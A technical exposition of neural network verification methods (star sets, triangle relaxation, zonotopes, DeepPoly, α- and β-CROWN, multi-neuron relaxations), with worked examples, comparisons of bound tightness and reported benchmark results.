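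In the two-input example, let the unsafe region be y ≥ 1.5. With both neurons active, this condition becomes 2·α1 ≥ 1.5, or α1 ≥ 0.75. With only h1 active it becomes α1 + α2 ≥ 1.5, and with only h2 active it becomes α1 - α2 ≥ 1.5. With neither active it becomes 0 ≥ 1.5, which is impossible. Since α1 and α2 equal x1 and x2 here, the three remaining pieces can be drawn in the input square: a trapezium along the edge x1 = 1 and a small triangle at each end of it. Together they cover about 14% of the square. The points (0.5, 1) and (0.5, -1) are both unsafe, but their midpoint (0.5, 0) gives y = 1, which is safe. The union of the pieces is therefore not convex, so no single star set could describe it.

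Tran and colleagues demonstrated this on an ACAS Xu network with an intruder straight ahead. The network satisfied the original property, so they made up a stricter one that forbids a score of at least 15.8 for "clear of conflict" together with a score of at most 15.09 for "strong right". Of the 421 star sets in the reachable set, 60 reached this unsafe region. Building the complete counterexample set from them took 0.99 seconds, not counting the earlier verification run that computed the 421 star sets.

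On average, about 95% of the verification time in these experiments went into computing the reachable set, and the rest into checking it. Checking further properties on the same inputs therefore takes little extra time, because the set can be reused, whereas Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, must be rerun for each property.

A complete counterexample set shows where the failures lie and how much of the input region they occupy, and Tran and colleagues suggest drawing training examples from it. The complete set is unnecessary for a yes-or-no answer, and they acknowledge that random simulation often finds a single counterexample faster. In 2019, they knew of no other method that could compute the complete set. Ladner and colleagues still list this capability among NNV's features in 2026.

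### Layer by layer or path by path

The 2019 algorithm takes all star sets through one layer before starting the next, so it has to store them all at once. It also has no outputs to check for violations until it has taken every set through the whole network.

Bak and colleagues reorganised the same computation as a search through a tree, in which each cut is a fork and each leaf is a final star set. Their program keeps a list of unfinished star sets and records the layer and neuron each has reached. It repeatedly takes one from the list and moves it forward by one neuron. If the neuron is unstable, the program splits the set and puts both halves back on the list. When a star set reaches the output, the program checks it against the unsafe region and stops at the first violation.

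Always taking the least advanced star set from the list next gives a breadth-first search, which is close to working layer by layer. Always taking the most advanced one gives a depth-first search, which follows one path to the end before it returns to the latest fork. Depth-first search needs much less memory because the list holds at most one postponed half for each cut on the current path. For an ACAS Xu network, that is at most 300 star sets, even if the full tree has hundreds of thousands of leaves.

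Bak and colleagues compared breadth-first and depth-first search on the first four properties of all 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of ten minutes for each of the 180 instances. Breadth-first search solved about 90 and depth-first search about 120. The gain came mainly from false properties. On network 2-2, for example, depth-first search found a violation of property 2 in 0.7 seconds, while breadth-first search ran out of time. When a property is true, both searches must visit every leaf, so their times hardly differ. Property 3 on network 1-2 took 533 seconds depth-first and 534 breadth-first.

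Changing the order does not change the star sets. For property 9, NNV and the new program, nnenum, both report 338,600 paths, which is also a useful check on both implementations. A depth-first search would have to continue past the first violation to find the complete counterexample set, but it could store only the unsafe pieces.

### Why the work divides among processor cores

After a split, propagating each half requires only its own centre, directions and predicate, along with the network's weights. Different cores can therefore process different star sets without exchanging intermediate results, and they can run the final checks independently too.

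Tran and colleagues distribute each layer's incoming star sets among the cores. Only one core works on the first layer, because that layer receives a single star set, and at the end of every layer the cores that finish early wait for the slowest.

Path enumeration avoids the waiting between layers, but some branches of the tree contain far more cuts than others, so a fixed division of the work would still be uneven. In nnenum, each thread keeps its own waiting list and searches its own part of the tree. When a thread runs out of work, the others move some of their unfinished star sets to a shared queue for it to take. This coordination takes little time. In a test on the instance with 484,555 paths, about 90% of the computing time was still spent propagating star sets when all cores were busy, and doubling the number of cores roughly halved the running time until every physical core was in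 use.

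## Approximate propagation with one set, and why it is tighter than zonotopes and simple linear bounds

The exact star method can double the number of star sets at every unstable neuron, while the approximate star method keeps a single star set from input to output. At an unstable neuron, the approximate method replaces the graph of ReLU with a small convex region that contains it. The final star set therefore over-approximates the reachable set.

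### The triangle relaxation

Suppose an unstable neuron's input x ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u, and call its output h. The graph of ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). Any convex region that contains this graph contains those three points, and therefore the whole triangle between them. The triangle is thus the smallest convex region available, and three inequalities describe it:

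h ≥ 0

h ≥ x

h ≤ u(x - l)/(u - l)

The two lower bounds hold because ReLU returns the larger of 0 and x. The upper bound means that the graph never rises above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). When x is negative, h is 0 and the right-hand side is at least 0, because x ≥ l. When x is positive, h equals x, and x(u - l) ≤ u(x - l) simplifies to x ≤ u.

In a star set, the neuron's input is x = c_i + V_i·α, where V_i is row i of V. Tran and colleagues make h a new predicate variable and add three rows to the predicate:

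-h ≤ 0

V_i·α - h ≤ -c_i

-(u/(u - l))·V_i·α + h ≤ u(c_i - l)/(u - l)

Coordinate i of the star set then becomes h. Its entry in the centre becomes 0, and its row of V becomes all zeros except for a 1 in the new column.

The last right-hand side differs from the one printed in the 2019 algorithm, which is (ul/(u - l))·(1 - c_i). The printed version looks like a mistake, since the comment on the same line gives the correct inequality, and substituting c_i + V_i·α for x there gives the version above. The later ImageStar paper by Tran and colleagues also has the right numbers in its example, where x = -1 + α, l = -3, u = 1, and the upper bound on h is 0.5 + 0.25α. The corrected formula gives the constant 0.5, while the printed one gives -1.5. In this example α is in [-2, 2], so a verifier using the printed formula would always get a negative upper bound on h, which contradicts h ≥ 0 and makes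 the star set empty. Since an empty set avoids every unsafe region, the verifier would "prove" any property.

### One layer, step by step

For each layer, the method does the following:

1. Apply the weights and biases to the centre and the directions, as in the exact method.
2. Find the range [l, u] of a neuron's input.
3. If the neuron is stable, leave its coordinate alone or set it to zero, again as in the exact method.
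4. If the neuron is unstable, add the new variable and the three constraints.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next neuron, and pass the single resulting star set to the next layer.

Avoiding splits makes the linear programs larger. For an ACAS Xu network, the final star set has at most 910 constraints and 305 predicate variables, whereas the exact method uses five predicate variables.

The new constraints never rule out any of the old values of α, because the triangle contains at least one h for every x in [l, u]. A non-empty star set therefore stays non-empty, and handling one neuron doesn't change the input ranges of the others in its layer, so the neurons can be handled in any order. In the exact method, by contrast, each cut removes part of the set.

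The method is sound because any input's coefficients α, together with the neurons' actual outputs as the values of the new variables, satisfy all the constraints. The network's output for that input therefore belongs to the final star set. This also holds if l and u are looser than necessary, since looser bounds only enlarge the triangle. NNV's "relaxed" mode uses this to solve fewer LPs, replacing the rest with estimates that take less computation. As *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) explains, the relaxed result contains the approximate star set, which contains the exact reachable set.

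In the two-input example, z1 = α1 + α2 and z2 = α1 - α2 both range over [-2, 2]. The method adds α3 for h1 and α4 for h2:

α3 ≥ 0, α3 ≥ α1 + α2, α3 ≤ 0.5(α1 + α2) + 1

α4 ≥ 0, α4 ≥ α1 - α2, α4 ≤ 0.5(α1 - α2) + 1

Adding the two upper bounds gives y = α3 + α4 ≤ α1 + 2, which is at most 3. The smallest possible value is 0, so the computed range is [0, 3]. This is tighter than the box's [0, 4] but looser than the true range [0, 2], and it does not prove that y is at most 2.5.

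The LP solver reaches y = 3 at α1 = 1, α2 = 0 and α3 = α4 = 1.5. But on the input (1, 0), both hidden neurons output 1 and y is only 2, so this is not a real counterexample. When an over-approximation overlaps the unsafe region, *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) runs simulations to look for a real violation and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

### The zonotope rule

A zonotope's coefficients range independently over [-1, 1], so a zonotope method can't add the three inequalities as constraints. DeepZ, the verifier introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), instead encloses the ReLU graph in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ.

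With λ = 0 this is just the box, with height u and width u - l. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the improvement as shearing the box. As λ increases, the parallelogram tilts to follow the graph and gets thinner. Its area is (1 - λ)·u·(u - l), until λ reaches u/(u - l) and the upper side passes through both ends of the graph. Beyond that point the area is λ·(-l)·(u - l), which increases again. The best slope is therefore λ = u/(u - l), and the area there is -ul. In terms of coefficients, the rule is

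h = λx + μ + με, with μ = -ul/(2(u - l))

where ε is a new coefficient in [-1, 1].

This parallelogram and the triangle have the same upper side, which *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes is the tightest upper bound a convex region can have here. All the extra area lies at the bottom, where the single line h ≥ λx replaces the two inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x. The parallelogram therefore contains negative outputs, down to ul/(u - l), which ReLU cannot produce. So although its area is always smaller than the box's, it isn't a subset of the box, and sometimes the box gives the better bound.

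Constrained zonotopes, which Debbas and colleagues use, remove this defect by adding h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x to the zonotope rule. These constraints cut the parallelogram down to exactly the triangle of the star method. The constrained version needs no more new coefficients than the plain zonotope, but it requires solving LPs. Adding further constraints may barely tighten the bounds. For low-precision networks, whose activations also round and clip, Debbas and colleagues compared using two constraints per unstable neuron against using up to four. The output ranges differed by less than 0.6%, and the simpler version was 35 to 46% faster.

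### The DeepPoly rule

The other common approach is bound propagation, which carries linear lower and upper bounds through the network without solving LPs. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, DeepPoly, which gives each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons. To find a neuron's range, DeepPoly replaces each earlier neuron with the appropriate bound, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain.

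At an unstable neuron, DeepPoly uses the same upper bound as the triangle relaxation but keeps only one of its two lower bounds. Keeping h ≥ 0 gives a triangle of area u(u - l)/2, and keeping h ≥ x gives one of area -l(u - l)/2. DeepPoly picks the smaller triangle, so it keeps h ≥ 0 if u ≤ -l and h ≥ x otherwise.

Singh and colleagues drop the other lower bound because keeping both would make the number of bounds grow exponentially during substitution. If a neuron in the next layer adds up p unstable neurons with positive weights, and each of these has two lower bounds, their sum has 2^p, one for every combination. With 25 such neurons, half the width of an ACAS Xu layer, that is about 34 million lower bounds for one neuron. The star method can keep both inequalities because it never substitutes them into each other. It stores three rows per unstable neuron, and the LP solver finds which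 of them limit the quantity it is optimising.

### Comparing the regions

The table gives the area of each region for a symmetric range and for the range in the ImageStar example.

| Method | Region | Area | l = -1, u = 1 | l = -3, u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Rectangle | u(u - l) | 2 | 4 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | Parallelogram | -ul | 1 | 3 |
| DeepPoly | Triangle with one lower bound | min(u, -l)·(u - l)/2 | 1 | 2 |
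| Star set | Smallest triangle | -ul/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The parallelogram always has twice the area of the star method's triangle. DeepPoly's region is also twice as large when the range is symmetric around zero, but its excess area shrinks as the range becomes lopsided, because the lower bound it discards would have removed less.

Area is only a rough guide because it is measured for one neuron in isolation. For DeepZ, Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole zonotope instead, but found that this took too much computation and would have prevented them from treating neurons one at a time. Area can still help in choosing which neurons to treat exactly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) ranks neurons in all layers by triangle area, treats those with the largest areas exactly, and relaxes the rest.

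For the same l and u, the star method's triangle lies inside each of the other three regions, which is a stronger property than having a smaller area. The advantage carries over from layer to layer because a smaller set gives ranges that are at least as tight, and tighter ranges give smaller triangles. So if the verifier finds its ranges by solving LPs, and rounding is ignored, the approximate star set is as tight as or tighter than the box, the DeepZ zonotope and the DeepPoly bounds for the same network and input set.

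### A one-input example

A function of one variable shows how much the lower bounds matter:

y = ReLU(x) - 0.25x, for x in [-1, 1]

A network can compute this with two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x + 1). The second is always active, so it equals x + 1 and passes x to the output layer, which computes y = h1 - 0.25·h2 + 0.25. The true range of y is [0, 0.75], with the minimum at x = 0 and the maximum at x = 1.

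*Star set.* The constraints h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x and h1 ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 form a triangle in the plane of x and h1, with corners (-1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Since y is linear in x and h1, it takes its extreme values at the corners, where it equals 0.25, 0 and 0.75 respectively. The resulting range, [0, 0.75], is exact because all three corners lie on the ReLU graph.

The zonotope rule gives h1 = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε, so y = 0.25x + 0.25 + 0.25ε, which ranges over [-0.25, 0.75]. The false minimum is at x = -1 and h1 = -0.5, which the constraint h1 ≥ 0 would exclude.

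*DeepPoly* again gives an upper bound of 0.75. For the lower bound, it can use either h1 ≥ 0, which gives y ≥ -0.25x ≥ -0.25, or h1 ≥ x, which gives y ≥ 0.75x ≥ -0.75. The two relaxations have equal area here, and DeepPoly then uses h1 ≥ 0, so it gets [-0.25, 0.75]. The false minimum of -0.25 is at x = 1 and h1 = 0, a point that h1 ≥ x would exclude. The line h1 ≥ 0.25x is also a valid lower bound and would give exactly 0, which is why later methods optimise the slope.

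*Box.* With h1 in [0, 1] and h2 in [0, 2], the range is [-0.25, 1.25].

The star method alone can prove that y is never below -0.1. The results for the two-input example are different:

| Method | One-input example | Two-input example |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 0.75] | [0, 2] |
| Approximate star set | [0, 0.75] | [0, 3] |
| DeepPoly | [-0.25, 0.75] | [0, 3] |
| Zonotope | [-0.25, 0.75] | [-1, 3] |
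| Box | [-0.25, 1.25] | [0, 4] |

In the two-input example, the zonotope has h1 = 0.5·z1 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε3 and h2 = 0.5·z2 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε4. Their sum is α1 + 1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4, which ranges over [-1, 3]. The zonotope therefore can't prove that the sum of two ReLU outputs is at least 0, which the box can. DeepPoly gives the same bounds as the star set here. Replacing h1 and h2 with their upper bounds gives y ≤ x1 + 2, the same inequality as before, and the lower bounds h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0 happen to be the right ones to keep.

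A different input set can remove the difference between star sets and zonotopes as well. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use the same small network with both inputs in [0, 1]. Now z1 is never negative, so only h2 needs relaxing, and both the star set and the DeepZ rule give [0, 2.5], while the true range is still [0, 2]. The zonotope still allows negative values of h2, but only where h1 is large enough to make up for them. (The paper itself arrives at [0, 3], because its worked example uses an error term twice as large as the DeepZ rule requires.)

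### Keeping the relations between neurons

The star method's tightness has another source besides the lower bounds, namely the predicate variables that all neurons share.

The two examples separate the effect of the shared variables from the effect of the triangle's two lower bounds. In the one-input example, a verifier that used the triangle at every unstable neuron but kept only each neuron's range, not the shared variables, would have only h1 in [0, 1] and h2 in [0, 2], which give the box's answer, [-0.25, 1.25]. Keeping the shared variables lowers the upper end of the output range to 0.75, even with the cruder DeepPoly or zonotope rule. Using both of the triangle's lower bounds then raises the lower end from -0.25 to 0. In the two-input example, the shared variables account for the whole improvement from 4 to 3.

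Zonotopes and DeepPoly also keep relations between neurons, which is the main reason both can do much better than boxes. Zonotopes do this by sharing coefficients, and DeepPoly recovers the relations when it substitutes bounds backwards. The star method has an advantage over them because it keeps both the relations and the two lower bounds, so it can use either bound when a later layer needs it, while DeepPoly has to choose one before it is clear which will matter.

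Relations between neurons can decide whether a proof succeeds several layers later. Singh and colleagues extend the two-input network with a second hidden layer, which computes a = ReLU(h1 + h2) and b = ReLU(h1 - h2). The network has two scores, a + b + 1 and b, and the property says that the first is always larger. DeepPoly's separate ranges for the scores are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. Subtracting them as if they were independent gives [-1, 5.5], which does not prove the property. But b cancels when the scores themselves are subtracted, leaving a + 1. DeepPoly bounds this by [1, 4], which proves the property. A star set gives the same result, because b is the same predicate variable in both scores and its coefficients cancel when the verifier subtracts one row of V from the other.

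The same effect matters when comparing two runs of a network on slightly different inputs. Athavale and colleagues bound the difference between the runs with a third zonotope, and they stress that all three zonotopes must share their coefficients. Otherwise, the bound would be no better than one found by subtracting the results of two separate analyses.

### How errors grow with depth

An approximation error in one layer widens the input ranges in the next. Neurons that are already unstable then get larger triangles, and the area quadruples if both l and u double. The wider ranges can also make stable neurons appear unstable, in which case the verifier introduces an unnecessary error.

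Both small networks illustrate the second problem. Suppose the output y of the one-input example feeds into another ReLU. Since y is never negative, this ReLU leaves it unchanged. The star set gives the exact range [0, 0.75], so the verifier treats the neuron as stable and adds no error. A zonotope or DeepPoly gives a lower bound of -0.25, so the verifier treats the neuron as unstable and needs another relaxation.

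Star sets have the same weakness when their own ranges are loose. In the two-input example, if the next neuron computes ReLU(y - 2.5), its true output is always 0 because y never exceeds 2. But the approximate star set allows y to reach 3, so the neuron's input appears to range over [-2.5, 0.5] and its output could be as high as 0.5. A weight of 10 in the next layer would increase this error to 5.

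An experiment by Tran and colleagues is consistent with this, though it used a single image of the digit 1. They searched for the largest change to every pixel value that each method could prove harmless. On two networks with one hidden layer, the zonotope, DeepPoly and approximate star methods all gave the same limit to four decimal places. On a network with five hidden layers and 250 neurons, the limits were 0.0087 for the zonotope, 0.0095 for DeepPoly and 0.0101 for the approximate star. The approximate star still fell well short of the exact method on a smaller five-layer network, where it reached 0.0048 compared with at least 0.0058.

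### Control loops

When a network controls a physical system, errors can build up over time as well as over layers. Consider a system with a single number x as its state, and a controller that adds

u = -0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(-x)

to the state at every step. (From here on, u is the control input, not an upper bound.) This is a roundabout way of writing u = -x/2, so the true state halves at each step. If x starts in [-1, 1], it lies in [-0.5, 0.5] one step later.

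A verifier that stores the states and the control inputs as two separate sets loses the link between them. Even if it computes the control set exactly, as [-0.5, 0.5], it has to allow x = 1 together with u = 0.5, so its range for the next state is [-1.5, 1.5]. The range grows by half at every step. After ten steps it is about [-58, 58], while the true range is about [-0.001, 0.001].

With a star set, the next state is x - 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2, where h1 and h2 are the outputs of the two ReLUs. The constraints include h1 ≥ x and h2 ≤ 0.5(1 - x), so the next state is at most

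x - 0.5x + 0.25(1 - x) = 0.25x + 0.25

which is at most 0.5. By symmetry it is at least -0.5, so the approximate star method gets the exact range. A zonotope gives 0.5x plus an error of up to 0.25, or [-0.75, 0.75]. That is loose, but it still shrinks by a quarter at every step. Shared variables therefore make the difference between growing and shrinking in this example, and the extra lower bound makes the shrinkage exact.

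The general rule is just as short. Let the physical system follow x' = Ax + Bu, where x' is the next state and A and B are fixed matrices. If the current states are c + Vα and one star set of the corresponding control inputs is c̃ + Ṽα, the next states are

(Ac + Bc̃) + (AV + BṼ)α

with the control set's predicate, which includes all the constraints on the current states. If the controller used the approximate method, V gets columns of zeros for the new variables.

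Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested this on an emergency braking system. One network chooses the braking force from the car's speed and its distance to an obstacle, and another converts the braking force and speed into an acceleration. The car starts 97 to 97.5 metres from the obstacle, at 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. Methods based on boxes and polytopes lose the relationship between braking force and speed, and their errors grew very large after two time steps of 1/15 second. The star method could follow the system for all 50 steps tested.

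The polytopes failed here because the method stored the speed and the braking force in separate sets, which lost the relation between them. A single polytope covering both would keep that relation but take far more computation.

Tran and colleagues ran an exact version of their method, which took 831 seconds for the 50 steps, and a faster version, which took 104 seconds. The faster version passed each set through the networks exactly, without the triangle relaxation, then enclosed all the resulting states in one box before the next step. Although this box discards the relation between speed and distance, the errors were almost zero for the first 45 steps and very small in the last five. In this system, the link between the state and the control input within each step apparently mattered most.

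The formula for the next state requires a linear physical system. For nonlinear systems, NNV as described by Tran and colleagues uses star sets for the network and zonotopes for the physics, so the result is an over-approximation even if the network analysis is exact.

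## Where the tightness of star sets ends

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains all of one ReLU's possible inputs and outputs. But in the two-input example, the approximate star method allows y = 3 when the true maximum is 2, because it relaxes the two hidden neurons separately.

### A combination that no input produces

The false maximum pairs the input (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.5. A convex relaxation of a single ReLU cannot exclude either value on its own. The input (1, 1) gives z1 = 2 and h1 = 2, and the input (-1, -1) gives z1 = -2 and h1 = 0. Averaging these points with weights 3/4 and 1/4 gives z1 = 1 and h1 = 1.5. A convex region that contains the ReLU graph also contains every weighted average of its points, so it must allow h1 = 1.5 when z1 = 1. The same argument works for h2 with the inputs (1, -1) and (-1, 1).

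But the two averages use different inputs, since the first pair averages to (0.5, 0.5) and the second to (0.5, -0.5). Every real input, and therefore every average of real inputs, satisfies h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so no single mixture of inputs gives h1 = h2 = 1.5.

In the plane of h1 and h2, the approximate star set is the box's square with one corner cut off, a pentagon of area 3.5. The pairs that the network can produce fill a triangle of area 2.

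A star set can store the missing constraint. With α3 for h1 and α4 for h2, the constraint is one more row in the predicate, α3 + α4 ≤ 2, and adding it makes the range of y exactly [0, 2]. So the limit comes from the triangle rule, not from the star set. Finding such constraints and proving them valid is the hard part. One way is to maximise h1 + h2 separately for each combination of active and inactive neurons, but k neurons can have 2^k combinations, the same growth that makes the exact star method slow.

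### The approximate star method is an LP relaxation

Researchers in optimisation reached the same relaxation by writing the whole network as one LP. The LP has variables for the network's inputs and for each neuron's input and output, equations for the affine layers, and the triangle's three inequalities for each unstable neuron. Substituting the equations into the inequalities leaves constraints on only the input coefficients and one variable per unstable neuron. These constraints are the predicate of the approximate star set.

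The triangles depend on each neuron's range [l, u], so the result also depends on how the verifier finds those ranges. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes two methods. LP-ALL solves LPs for the range of every neuron, layer by layer, and then for the output. LP-LAST takes the hidden neurons' ranges from a faster, looser method and solves LPs only for the output. The approximate star method is the same as LP-ALL if it computes its ranges with LPs. NNV's relaxed mode can be looser than LP-ALL.

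### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues asked whether better single-neuron relaxations would ever be enough. They showed that DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN (a bound propagation method much like DeepPoly) and several others relax each neuron separately, so none of them can give tighter bounds than LP-ALL. Some verifiers instead work with the dual problem, searching for the best weights on the constraints. They also proved that these verifiers cannot give tighter bounds than LP-ALL, even if the dual is taken from the original problem without relaxing it first.

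They then measured how tight bounds can get within this limit. Solving LPs for every neuron was so slow that they spread the work over a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows some of their results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each entry bounds the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some change of at most ε per pixel. The true value comes from an exact solver, which often reached its one-hour time limit and then gave only a range.

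| Training | ε | True robust error | LP-ALL can guarantee at most | Fast dual method can guarantee at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To suit the relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| To suit the relaxation | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

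In the first three rows, LP-ALL closed between 18 and 44% of the gap between the fast method and the true value, depending on the row and on where the true value lies within its range. The last two rows differ because the training method had shaped the network so that the relaxation works well on it. LP-ALL almost reaches the true value at ε = 0.3, but the network fails on most images at that ε.

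A second experiment measured the largest change that each method could prove harmless on ten images from each of two datasets. For digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest change with which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the change proved harmless. The attack may account for part of that gap by missing smaller changes, but the table suggests that the relaxation is the main cause, at least for small ε. At ε = 0.03, for example, the attack succeeded on 4.17% of the images, and the exact solver could raise this only to 4.18%.

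These results explain why researchers since 2019 have put less effort into improving the single-neuron relaxation. Verifiers since then either compute the same bounds faster or use information that the triangle relaxation leaves out.

### Tuning the slope instead of solving an LP

DeepPoly keeps one of the triangle's two lower bounds, h ≥ 0 or h ≥ x. Every line between them, h ≥ sx with a slope s from 0 to 1, is also valid. α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient steps, much as one trains a network. (The α in the name is this slope and has nothing to do with predicate variables.)

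In the one-input example, y = ReLU(x) - 0.25x with x in [-1, 1], the bound is

y ≥ (s - 0.25)x ≥ -|s - 0.25|

At s = 0, DeepPoly's choice, this gives -0.25, and the worst input is x = 1. Raising s improves the bound until it reaches 0, the star set's bound, at s = 0.25. Above 0.25, the worst input switches to x = -1 and the bound gets worse. No step requires an LP solver. The verifier can stop at any point because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

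LP duality explains the agreement with the star set. The inequality h ≥ sx is the sum of s times h ≥ x and (1 − s) times h ≥ 0. The optimal value of an LP can always be obtained as a weighted sum of its constraints, so the best slopes correspond to the weights that an LP solver would find.

Whether tuned bounds match or beat "the LP" depends on which LP one means:

- If both methods use the same fixed ranges for the hidden neurons and the slopes are optimal, the bounds are equal. If the gradient steps stop early, the tuned bound is looser.
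- α-CROWN can also tune the slopes that determine the hidden neurons' ranges, which makes the triangles themselves smaller. It can then beat an LP whose ranges were fixed in advance by a looser method. Xu and colleagues show a case where the tuned bound soon overtakes such an LP, though a new LP built on the tuned ranges is slightly tighter again.
- α-CROWN can't beat LP-ALL, nor therefore an approximate star set with LP-computed ranges. In each layer, the LPs start from ranges at least as tight as the tuned ones and find the best weights, so their results are at least as tight too.

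So when Xu and colleagues write that tuned bounds can be tighter than LP bounds, they mean LP bounds from something like LP-LAST. Tuning the slopes can't make bounds tighter than the barrier allows either. In the two-input example, the bound y ≤ 3 uses only the triangles' upper sides, which have no slope to tune.

### Splitting only where necessary

The exact star method avoids the barrier by splitting at every unstable neuron. Branch and bound instead uses a relaxation to bound each piece, and splits the piece further only if that bound does not settle the property.

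To prove y ≤ 2.5 in the two-input example, a verifier might first split on the sign of z1. Where z1 ≤ 0, h1 is 0 and the relaxation gives y ≤ 2, which proves the bound for this piece. Where z1 ≥ 0, the relaxation still allows y = 3, at the input (1, 1) with h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Splitting that piece on z2 gives y ≤ 2 in both halves. The proof needs three pieces, while the exact star method produces four. The verifier could also split the input. The triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 2.5 when the range of x2 is cut into three equal slices, while interval arithmetic needs four.

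A star set or an LP represents a split as one more constraint. Bound propagation can treat the split neuron as linear, but it cannot also require the inputs to lie on the corresponding side of the split. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with such a method is incomplete, because it may fail to decide a property even after splitting every neuron. Their verifier therefore uses an LP solver when bound propagation cannot decide the property.

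*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for the LP solver by adding a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. For a lower bound, the verifier subtracts βz from the expression if the split requires z ≥ 0, and adds βz if it requires z ≤ 0. Neither change can raise the expression where the split's constraint holds, so the result is still a valid lower bound.

Take the piece where both hidden neurons are active, so that y = 2·x1. Without multipliers, bound propagation gives y ≥ -2, because x1 can be -1 somewhere in the square. With both multipliers equal to 1, the expression becomes

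2·x1 - (x1 + x2) - (x1 - x2) = 0

which is the true minimum on this piece.

The multipliers can also show that a piece is empty. Suppose a third hidden neuron has input z3 = z1 + 1, and the verifier reaches the piece where z1 ≥ 0 and z3 ≤ 0. These conditions can't both hold. With the same multiplier β on both splits, the verifier adds β(z3 - z1), which equals β. The lower bound then grows without limit as β increases, which proves that the piece contains no inputs.

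With optimal slopes and multipliers, β-CROWN gives the same bound as the LP with all the split constraints, if both use the same fixed ranges. It is complete when combined with branch and bound, and doesn't need an LP solver.

In practice, β-CROWN's advantage is that it can handle many more branches. On one classifier of small colour photographs that Wang and colleagues tested, an older LP-based verifier took 2,368 seconds per property on average, explored about 1,000 branches and timed out on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN, using the same rule for choosing which neuron to split, took 226 seconds, explored about 510,000 branches and timed out on 6%. That is roughly 0.4 milliseconds per branch instead of 2.3 seconds, though β-CROWN ran on a GPU and the older verifier's figures come from other researchers' experiments.

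### Looking at all of a neuron's inputs

The triangle is optimal only if one describes a neuron by its weighted sum z. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, keep the separate inputs that go into the sum. For h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) on the square, their formula gives two upper bounds:

h1 ≤ 1 + x1 and h1 ≤ 1 + x2

The triangle's upper bound, h1 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1, is the average of h1 ≤ 1 + x1 and h1 ≤ 1 + x2, so it is weaker than the pair wherever x1 and x2 differ. For the second neuron, the bounds are h2 ≤ 1 + x1 and h2 ≤ 1 - x2. Adding h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 - x2 gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum. In this example, treating the neurons one at a time is enough to find that maximum, provided that each relaxation refers to x1 and x2 separately.

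The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the neuron's number of inputs. By the paper's formula, a neuron with 50 inputs, as in most layers of an ACAS Xu network, can have up to about 3 × 10^15. But a verifier needs only a few of them. It solves the LP with the triangle, checks whether the solution violates any of the stronger inequalities, and if so, adds the most violated one and solves again. Finding that inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs. At the false maximum, where x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and h1 = 1.5, the search returns h1 ≤ 1 + x2, which limits h1 to 1 there.

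The formula gives the smallest convex region when the neuron's inputs range over a box. In deeper layers, the inputs are outputs of earlier neurons and depend on each other, so some looseness remains. Even so, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report that a bound propagation method using these inequalities did better than the best results possible with the triangle.

### Constraints on several neurons

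A multi-neuron constraint such as h1 + h2 ≤ 2 jointly limits neurons that the triangle relaxation bounds separately. Wang and colleagues compared two verifiers that use such constraints, kPoly and PRIMA, with OptC2V, the LP-based method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, and with β-CROWN plus splitting. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images for which each method could prove that no allowed change alters the label. The last column gives an upper limit on this percentage, obtained from attacks.

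| Convolutional network | DeepPoly | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | β-CROWN with splitting | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 15.8 | 34.7 | 43.6 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Digits, large | 71.1 | 73.6 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| Colour photographs, small | 35.9 | 39.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 48.1 |

All three stronger relaxations improve on DeepPoly, but splitting with a fast bound, as β-CROWN does, works better still. β-CROWN was also faster on the small digit network, taking an average of 7 seconds per image, compared with 42 for PRIMA and 477 for kPoly. Semidefinite relaxations are convex relaxations that capture interactions within a layer but require more computation. In a separate comparison, they did worse than β-CROWN on all seven networks and took more than 20 hours per image.

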